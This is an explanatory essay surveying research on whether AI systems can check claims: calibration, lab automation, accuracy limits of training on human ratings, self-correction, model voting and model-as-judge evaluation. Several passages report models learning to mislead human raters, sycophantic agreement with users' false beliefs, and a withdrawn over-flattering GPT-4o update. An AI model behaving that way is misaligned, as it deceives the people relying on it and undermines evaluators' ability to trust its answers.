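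The claim about metacognition is that a language model cannot monitor its own uncertainty, so when it writes "I'm not sure", that is just another string of words. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, support this with a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. People and models often reached the same verdict. But when a source was politically controversial and the evidence about it was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a firm verdict. The models tended to classify the source confidently, even when the material they received described the evidence as uncertain.

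This fault matters for verification because a checker that sounds equally sure of everything gives no warning of its mistakes. But finding it in some models doesn't show that every language model must have it. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers have had a reason to train models to guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a different kind of training, which uses signals about a model's own performance to teach it to express its uncertainty more faithfully. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) presents a more sceptical view of whether models monitor themselves.

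Researchers can measure how well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy without resolving that dispute. They can collect the answers to which it assigned 80% confidence and count how many were right. If about 80% were, its confidence is informative at that level, whether or not the model has anything like a person's feeling of doubt. The same count would show whether the people who withheld judgement about the news sources were too cautious.

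The differences in motivation and value are harder to turn into predictions of this kind. People who care about the truth may look harder for it, but hoping for a particular outcome may also lead them to see what they want to see. Concealing who received the placebo improves a drug trial by keeping such hopes from affecting the results.

### How people reach the world

The same-limit reply also applies to the idea that AI systems lack contact with the world because they receive only processed data, since people receive processed signals too. When a person looks at a carton of milk, cells in the retina convert light into electrical signals, and nerves carry those signals to the brain, which never touches the milk. If contact with the world requires unprocessed signals, people have no contact with it either, and the argument would show that they cannot verify anything.

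A defender of the argument can answer that people don't just receive signals but can also lean closer, pick up the carton and shake it. This ability is an important advantage. If a photograph of a full fridge were taped in front of a fixed camera, the camera would produce the same picture whether the fridge was full or empty, but somebody who could move to one side would discover the trick. They would do so by acting and comparing the results, which a robot with a movable camera can also do, but a person watching the fixed camera's picture from another city can't.

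Human science also extends to things that people cannot experience with their bodies, such as radio waves from space. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell noticed a small, odd trace on the paper charts of a radio telescope in Cambridge. Faster recordings showed pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. The signal might have come from a fault in the equipment, so her colleagues looked for it with another telescope and found it there as well. Its source was the first known pulsar, a type of rapidly spinning star. The astronomers established this from marks on paper and a comparison between instruments, without any bodily experience of a pulsar.

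This example counts against the richer meaning of "contact". People can verify claims about things they have never experienced, as long as those things affect their instruments and they can tell a real signal from a fault. With the weaker meaning, the premise about AI is false. A thermometer reading is not a human report, and neither is a picture from a robot's camera. People built the camera and may have labelled the pictures from which the system learned to recognise milk, but what the camera shows today depends on what is in the fridge.

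The argument does establish an architectural limit for language models without tools, which cannot check claims like the one about today's milk.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

Taking a picture is a modest kind of contact with the world. An AI system has more contact if it can decide what to measure, carry out the measurement and revise its conclusions because of the result. Machines have done this since at least 2009, when Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robotic laboratory for studying yeast. Biologists believed that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes produced them. Adam proposed candidate genes, selected strains of yeast that lacked them, grew the strains in different nutrients and measured their growth. If removing a gene changed growth as predicted, this supported the hypothesis. The researchers later confirmed Adam's conclusions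 with manual experiments.

Adam reasoned with an explicit model of yeast metabolism that its makers had given it, not with a language model. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar loop built around a language model, GPT-5. The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them and instruments measured how much protein each one produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and chose what to try next. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the system had reduced the cost by 40% compared with the best previous result.

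Before the robots ran a mixture, GPT-5 could only predict its yield from what it had read and from earlier rounds. The measurement then depended on how much protein had formed, and a poor yield would have changed what was tried in the next round. The laboratory as a whole therefore verified claims of the form "this mixture produces more protein than that one". No human report contained those results, because nobody had made those mixtures before.

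People still chose the goal and the protein, built the robots and instruments, wrote software to reject designs that the robots could not carry out, handled the reagents, and supervised the work. Searching for a cheaper recipe is also a narrower task than testing a theory, because each mixture receives a score and the system doesn't have to decide what would count as evidence. Adam came closer to testing a theory, but only within the model of metabolism that its makers had provided.

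Human scientists also depend on equipment that other people built, and many work on questions that somebody else chose. They differ more from GPT-5 in how they can respond when equipment fails. If a robot's pipette clogs, GPT-5 receives a strange number and may treat it as a property of the mixture, while a technician can walk over and look at the pipette. Somebody could give GPT-5 a camera and a second instrument to cross-check results, as Bell's colleagues had a second telescope, but GPT-5 would still have to identify a possible fault before using them.

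The version of the argument about text-only models does not apply to these laboratories. A philosopher who thinks real contact requires conscious experience could still object, because the experiments did not require Adam or GPT-5 to feel anything. But that philosopher would have to explain what experience would have added to the measurement of the protein, which human scientists would have read off the same instrument.

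## The argument that training on human judgement caps accuracy

Even a system with cameras and robots has to interpret what they record, and today's language models learned to interpret things largely from people. This is the basis of another argument for a limit on AI:

1. A language model learns what is true from texts that people wrote and from people's ratings of its answers.
2. Those texts and ratings contain human errors.
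3. Training rewards the model for matching them, errors included.
4. The model therefore cannot be more accurate than the people it learned from.

Pupils also learn from fallible parents, teachers and books. If that capped their accuracy, no generation could know more than the one before. A defender of the argument can answer that pupils later test what their teachers told them, whereas a model only receives more human text and ratings. The argument therefore depends on whether human judgement is the only thing that shapes a model, and on whether a learner shaped only by human judgement can still become more accurate than its teachers.

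### Popular falsehoods

The best-known evidence for the argument is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, even though "No comment" counted as truthful. A human participant scored 94%.

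Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A model that is better at predicting human text is also better at predicting people's false beliefs. The larger models did better on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions, so the wording alone does not explain the result.

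The comparison with the human is less informative because the participant could use the internet, while the models had to answer from memory. Lin and colleagues also chose about half of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding any it consistently got right. This made that model look worse, but larger models did worse than smaller ones in other model families too.

The trend did not last. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) tested newer models on a revised version in which they choose between one true and one false answer. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of these, was probably close to human performance. More capable models now tend to score higher, apparently even when developers have trained them only to predict text, and further training improves the scores substantially.

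Some of this success may come from the wording of the answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model can separate true answers from false ones in the revised test without seeing the questions, using six features that include the answer's length and whether it opens with a negation. Popular myths still mislead some small models. In *TriEval* (2026), three of them scored between 40% and 83% and did worst on widely repeated myths, though the test had only 30 questions.

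### What raters reward

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask them to choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters do not judge answers on accuracy alone. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) notes that they often prefer fluent or confident answers even when those answers are wrong. According to research summarised in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), raters also favour long answers, lists, bold text, emojis and agreement with the user's views.

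Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Reward models commonly give each answer a score r such that:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 73% of the time, the agreeing answer scores one point higher. In an idealised version of the training, developers multiply each answer's probability by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. They then rescale the results to add up to 1.

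Suppose the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4. If β is 2, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so the model then agrees 65% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, it would agree 3% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

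Human ratings therefore pushed towards the truth on most of these questions but against it on a large minority. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score for agreeing with a user's false belief, but developers then need some other way to find out which beliefs are false.

Training on human ratings can also make errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. Training the model on human preferences raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task, but did not make the model better at either. The problem also occurs in commercial products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models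 Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### Scattered errors and shared errors

The evidence supports the argument's claim that models pick up human errors. But they may still be more accurate than the people they learn from, because a model that learns from many people can compare their judgements.

Suppose three people label statements as true or false, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such labellers, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if they all get the same 30% of statements wrong, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, however many labellers there are.

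Real errors are usually a mixture of shared and independent ones. In the middle column below, everyone is wrong about the same 10% of the statements, and errors on the rest are independent. To be right 70% of the time overall, each labeller must judge about 78% of the remaining statements correctly.

| Labellers | All errors independent | Everyone wrong about the same 10% | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
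| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% | 70% |

A learner that has only these labels can therefore remove errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that many people share. A majority vote can even be less accurate than one person's answer. If 60% of people believe a myth, one person chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote of eleven randomly chosen people has only a 25% chance.

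A language model can give the majority's answer without anyone counting labels. If 70% of the texts that answer a question give one answer and 30% give another, a model that predicts text well will assign roughly those probabilities. Developers can control how the model picks between the answers with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable answer, which is the majority's. Lin and colleagues ran their main test at a temperature of zero, so GPT-3 gave a myth every time it had learned that the myth was the most likely answer.

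### A chess model that beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could outplay every player it had learned from. They trained small language models on human games from the chess site Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of the moves. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They did not tell the models the rules, show them the board or rate their moves. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to various strengths.

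The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated about 500 points above an opponent can expect to score more than nine points in ten games. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because it performs like the average of all its teachers. Lowering the temperature helps when weak players make different blunders but many of them find the sensible move. In the experiment, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. The researchers suspect that the third model failed because players rated up to 1500 vary less in the moves they choose, and measurements of common positions support this. They also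 say that removing these errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

A model can also surpass its teachers by means other than a majority vote. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right. In another experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect.

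Abreu and colleagues argue that this second method can also overcome misconceptions that most people share, if those who know better write about the subject more often. For example, most people may be wrong about a rare disease, but a model can still learn the truth because doctors write most of the texts about it.

They also tested the model on facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know who taught a certain painter, and another where that teacher lived. The model correctly answered questions such as where the painter's teacher lived 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote down the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time. A model can therefore sometimes state a truth that none of its sources contained, though these experiments involved short chains of simple facts.

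### Weak supervisors and strong students

A model may also contain knowledge that the people who label its training examples lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a small model in place of the human labeller. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could perform.

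The student's result is measured as the share it recovers of the performance gap between its supervisor and a copy of the student trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded it for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

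The kind of error mattered as much as the number. In an experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, it copied them and hardly improved. This fits the labeller arithmetic, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes recent theory with a similar conclusion, that students inherit systematic mistakes unless something in the data allows them to correct these.

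Burns and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 surpassed its supervisor because it had already learned a great deal from human text. Their experiment shows that a student can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on, but not that it can be more accurate than everything people have written.

Later work tried to do without the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model labels a set of examples itself. The method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other, then trains the model on them. On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school maths problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators.

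A clear weakness of the method is that labels can be consistent and still wrong. Wen, Ankner and their colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference and did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that the information missing from the labels comes from the model's earlier training, which again consisted largely of human text.

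In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of AI agents. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. The agents recovered 97% in five more days. But they could submit as many attempts as they liked and received a score based on the correct answers each time, so those answers guided their search even though the student did not train on them. One of the best methods showed no clear improvement when tried on a much larger commercial model.

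### Training without a human verdict

The argument's first premise is false for models that also learn from something other than human opinion. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned which moves worked from the results of games against itself. No human player's skill therefore limited it, and it became far stronger than Stockfish was at the time.

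Developers can check code by running it. In *RLAnything* (2026), the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. Tests can be wrong or miss errors, so the system also trains a model to write better ones. A valid test earns a point for each faulty program that fails it, and an invalid test loses a point for each faulty program that passes it.

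In mathematics, the reward can come from a proof assistant, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Laboratory measurements can also serve as rewards. For example, developers could use the protein yields that guided GPT-5's choice of mixtures to check a model's predictions during training.

Forecasts can be checked against later events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models that read news published before a certain date and predict whether something will happen afterwards. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has the lowest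 expected penalty, so overstating its certainty doesn't help the model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that training on outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration.

This kind of training has to wait for the answers. Every evening at eight, the system in *FutureWorld* (2026) collects questions that should have an answer the next day. It looks up the outcomes 24 and a half hours later and trains on them. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find the answers in time. Its training therefore favours events that websites report quickly.

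People still write the rules, many of the tests and the news reports used to check answers. But they do not decide whether each answer sounds right, so a merely persuasive answer receives no reward unless the check is faulty. Wei's verifier's law applies to this kind of training, which covers only tasks with a usable check.

### Claims with no quick check

Many claims can't readily be checked against the world. A trial of whether a diet at twenty prevents dementia at seventy would take fifty years. There may be no surviving evidence of what a medieval king said in private on a certain day. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a war would have started if an assassin had missed. On questions like these, a model has to rely on human texts and ratings, consistency, and whatever related evidence it can find.

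People have corrected many errors that nearly everyone shared, usually by finding new evidence. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium in patients' stomachs, and later trials showed that ulcers were much less likely to return when antibiotics had killed it. Asking more doctors would only have confirmed the mistake. A model trained only on the medical texts of 1980 would probably have repeated it, but an AI system that could examine the samples and run the trials would have had the same evidence that changed doctors' minds.

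Without such evidence, people compare sources, look for contradictions and criticise one another's arguments. AI systems can use these methods too, but the methods can fail for both when everyone starts from the same false assumption. People may have a better way to check claims about their own experiences and preferences, since someone reading two poems doesn't need to guess which one they prefer.

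People can also give a difficult question far more attention than raters usually give it. A historian may spend years on a disputed document, while the people in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and their colleagues had at most ten minutes for each judgement. Developers could pay for more careful ratings, so this is a limit of current practice.

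## Models checking themselves and one another

Careful human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model check answers instead, sometimes the same model that wrote them. Critics object that this is circular:

1. If no measurement, proof checker or other outside check settles a question, a model's second opinion draws on the same source as its first.
2. The second opinion therefore repeats the errors of the first.
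3. Further checks of this kind make an answer look more certain without making it more likely to be true.

The earlier drug-trial example shows how shared mistakes weaken a second check. Of the 135 claims that passed the first check, 90 were true, or 67%, and an independent second check raised the share to 97%. A second check that made exactly the same mistakes would pass all 135 again and leave the share at 67%. Real checks usually fall in between. If the second check gave the same verdict as the first on half of the claims and was independent on the rest, it would pass about 86 true claims and 24 false ones, so 78% would be true.

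Producing more answers doesn't make up for a faulty check. With 10,000 candidates of the same quality, the first check would accept 900 true claims and 450 false ones, so 67% of the accepted claims would still be true. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes a similar point about systems that keep generating solutions until one passes a set of tests. Extra attempts cannot lower the chance that a wrong solution passes the tests, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power the system uses.

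The same calculation applies to human checkers. In 1980, a patient who asked a second doctor about an ulcer would probably have heard about stress again, because both doctors had learned from similar textbooks. The argument therefore depends on its second step, and researchers can test how often a model's second answer repeats the errors in its first.

### Asking a model to think again

In early tests, models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 and other models of the time to answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no hint about whether they had been right. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen for every model on every test. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89% and Llama 2's from 62% to 36.5%.

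Some earlier studies had reported large improvements, but the researchers had used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 rose from 76% to 90% on a multiple-choice test this way. Someone who picks another option at random after learning that their answer is wrong will also improve. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models couldn't reliably find mistakes in a chain of reasoning, though they could often correct them if the researchers told them where the mistakes were.

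Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning and recheck their work before they answer. *AhaPro* (2026) uses picture puzzles that stand for Chinese phrases to compare the first answer such a model favours in its reasoning with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash made no net gain, excluding a correction from one phrase to a close variant.

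Whether a review helps also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect as follows:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

Suppose a review corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses almost three. Zhang tested 29 open models, including Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which first solved 1,220 of 1,319 school maths problems. A second attempt corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, though the test cut off much of the model's reasoning because it was too long. On yes-or-no questions about a text, revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models.

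Models correct themselves much better when they have an easy way to check their answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. This is an NP problem, so a model can check an answer by substituting the values into the formula. Reviewing its own answers raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a wrong answer to a right one on 10.6% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%.

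Finding an answer and checking it are different tasks, so a model can make different mistakes in each even when it draws on the same source. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists other reasons why a model may catch its own errors. It can compare several of its attempts, see where they conflict, and concentrate on one disputed claim. It can also look up a source for that claim or redo a calculation, which brings in evidence that the first attempts lacked.

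Such checks are harder to find for open-ended judgements. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, collected 248 decisions from research projects that AI agents had carried out under human supervision. In each case, a senior researcher had corrected the agent's plan. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and three other models had to choose between the original plan and the corrected one, then reviewed their choice twice without feedback. In the first review, the five models together fixed 422 errors and introduced 302. In the second, they fixed 264 and introduced 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second.

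Sun and colleagues mostly kept cases on which the models' choices varied, so these figures don't measure how often models' choices vary in ordinary research. In one case, a second review undid a correction made in the first. A small language model had scored zero on some coding tasks, and the project notes said that earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring program. Claude Opus 5 first chose to try a larger model. On the first review it suspected the scoring program, which was faulty, but on the second it went back to the larger model. It could have found that the notes were wrong by reading the program's code, which was among the files available to it.

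### Voting on questions without an easy check

Developers can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, instead of asking it to review one answer. Huang and colleagues found that a vote among nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths from 77% to 88%. A debate between copies of the model, which also used nine answers, reached 83%.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, examined whether voting also helps on questions whose answers are hard to check. They used five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures. The researchers then combined the answers by five rules:

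- **Majority:** take the most common answer.
- **Highest confidence:** take the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
- **Confidence-weighted:** count votes in proportion to stated confidence.
- **Popularity-weighted:** count votes in proportion to how popular the model expected the answer to be.
- **Surprisingly popular:** take the answer that received more votes than the models predicted.

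The last rule, which comes from research on human crowds, picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 80% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20% know that it isn't. The first group expects 95% of people to say yes, while the second knows the mistake is common and expects 80%. The average prediction is then 92% yes and 8% no. "No" gets 20% of the votes, so the rule correctly picks it. This works only if some voters know the truth and also know that most others don't.

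The table shows the percentage of right answers for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, at a temperature of 1. BoolQ consists of factual questions, Com2Sense of questions about whether a short scenario makes sense, and Predict-the-Future of questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

| Test (number of questions) | Single answer | Majority | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Popularity-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
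|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (35) | 21 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 23 | 25 |
| BoolQ (100) | 70 | 70 | 69 | 71 | 67 | 72 |
| Com2Sense (100) | 76 | 77 | 73 | 72 | 69 | 75 |
| Predict-the-Future (100) | 52 | 52 | 55 | 54 | 49 | 52 |

No rule helped consistently. The other models showed larger changes in both directions. A majority vote raised GPT-oss-20B from 74% to 80% on BoolQ but lowered it from 63% to 39% on Com2Sense. The drop is odd because the right answer must have received, on average, at least 39% of the votes on the questions where it lost, yet the models' majority answers hardly ever changed with the temperature. Differences in how the researchers scored single answers and votes may partly explain the drop.

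Pooling the votes of all five models, 125 per question, did not produce a reliable rule either. On Humanity's Last Exam, doing the opposite of the "surprisingly popular" rule would have been right 80% of the time, but on the other tests it was no better than chance. Nobody could have known in advance whether to follow the rule or do the opposite. The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at telling which answer was right.

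Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same questions. To test whether these come only from shared beliefs, they gave the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If all four letters were equally common, a score of 0.35 would mean agreeing on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. The score already corrects for two models both choosing the same letter often, so something in the strings must have influenced their choices in the same direction. Models can therefore share habits as well as beliefs, but agreement on arbitrary letters is weak evidence of how often they share a mistake about the world.

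The experiment has other limits. It included none of the leading commercial models. All the questions had two possible answers, and the models had to reply with a single word. With 100 questions, each result is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. For Humanity's Last Exam, the source of 35 of the questions, the exam's makers rejected questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. Similar models will often give the same wrong answers to yes-or-no questions chosen this way, and the five models here were right only 10% to 28% of the time.

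A later version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, concludes that agreement among models does not prove an answer is true but may help flag questions that need a proper check.

### Juries of different models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) reported a more favourable result. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared three ways of choosing one. The first took the most common answer among the twelve, and the second had a single model score each solution. The third used a "jury" of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each juror solved the problem once without seeing the twelve solutions, and the jury's most common answer decided the choice.

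| Test (number of problems) | Most common of twelve | One model scoring | Jury | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (30) | 37% | 30% | 57% | 57% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad maths (674) | 65% | 62% | 73% | 79% |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33% | 26% | 36% | 53% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (1,000) | 44% | 44% | 46% | 49% |

The last column shows how often at least one of the twelve solutions was correct. On AIME 2024, the jury picked a correct solution whenever there was one, while the single model did worse than a simple vote.

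Liu compared groups of equal average accuracy to test whether the jury had won only because some of its members were better at maths than Qwen. Different models still beat one model answering repeatedly by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. That is only about four or five problems, but the correlations between errors also support this result. They were 0.68 for repeated answers from one model and 0.47 for models from different families.

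Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that combining answers works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out the wrong ones. That can't explain the result from Liu, whose jury had no verifier and relied only on agreement. A better explanation is that maths problems have many possible wrong answers. Suppose five models are each right 40% of the time, with independent errors. If every wrong answer is different, two models that agree must be right, and the most common answer is right 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong answers are the same, so the majority is right only 32% of the time.

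The two studies also agree more closely on factual questions. On GPQA, the jury's advantage over a simple vote was small enough to be due to chance. When all four jurors gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on a set of competition maths problems but only 77% of the time on GPQA. Liu found shared conventions in the unanimous mistakes, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Adding similar models to the jury would not expose such a mistake.

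When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options, where two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so juries of models may become less useful as models improve.

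In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't mean that the group knew the answers, because fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

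Unanimous agreement among models can also be more reliable for some questions than for others. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models which rules a simple program could check. A program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". When all four models said that a program could check a rule from financial or AI regulation, they were right 97% of the time. For rules written for an AI agent already in use, the figure was 83%. The models erred in different directions on the regulations, but all four overestimated how many of the agent's rules a program could check. These percentages are approximate because another language model supplied most of the labels treated as correct.

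Rhodes first tried using another model as a referee. Agreement with the referee rose from 30% to 77% across groups of rules, but the share of rules that a program could actually check did not rise with it. The referee missed the same problems as the panel. Rhodes then had the system write the program for each rule and tested whether the program's verdict changed when the relevant facts in the record changed. This test checks whether the result depends on the facts, which is close to the definition of verification, and it no longer relies on a model's judgment of the rule.

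### Measuring accuracy with an imperfect judge

Developers also use models as judges to measure how often another model is right. Experts could mark every answer, but their labels are expensive. A cheaper method is to have experts mark a few answers and a judge mark many. The judge may be too generous or too harsh, so the developers estimate this bias from the answers that both have marked, and correct for it:

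estimated accuracy = judge's average mark on many answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on a few

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many expert labels a model judge can save. The judge and the expert each label an answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the expert's label counts as ground truth. If developers choose answers at random and use a method that is right on average, the judge can make each expert label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the expert's. This limit holds even if the judge labels an unlimited number of answers.

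| Correlation ρ | Each expert label is worth at most | Expert labels needed to do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 |

Dorner and colleagues also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. Using the judge can then reduce the number of expert labels developers need by at most half, for example from 1,000 to 500.

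Suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 answers, the model gets 900 right, and the judge marks 810 of those as right and 90 as wrong. Of the 100 wrong answers, the judge marks 90 as wrong and 10 as right. So half of the 180 answers that the judge marks as wrong are right. The correlation between the judge's marks and whether the answers are right is about 0.62, and the developers still need about 610 expert labels. If the judge made exactly the same errors as the model, it would mark all 1,000 answers as right and save no labels.

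Without expert labels, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. If one model gets those 80 and five more right, and a second gets those 80 and ten more right, the judge will give the first a score of 95 and the second a score of 90, because it marks answers wrong when they differ from its own.

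In tests on general knowledge and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that using AI models as judges rarely cut the number of ground-truth labels needed to evaluate a model by more than half. The exceptions came mainly when strong models judged much weaker ones.

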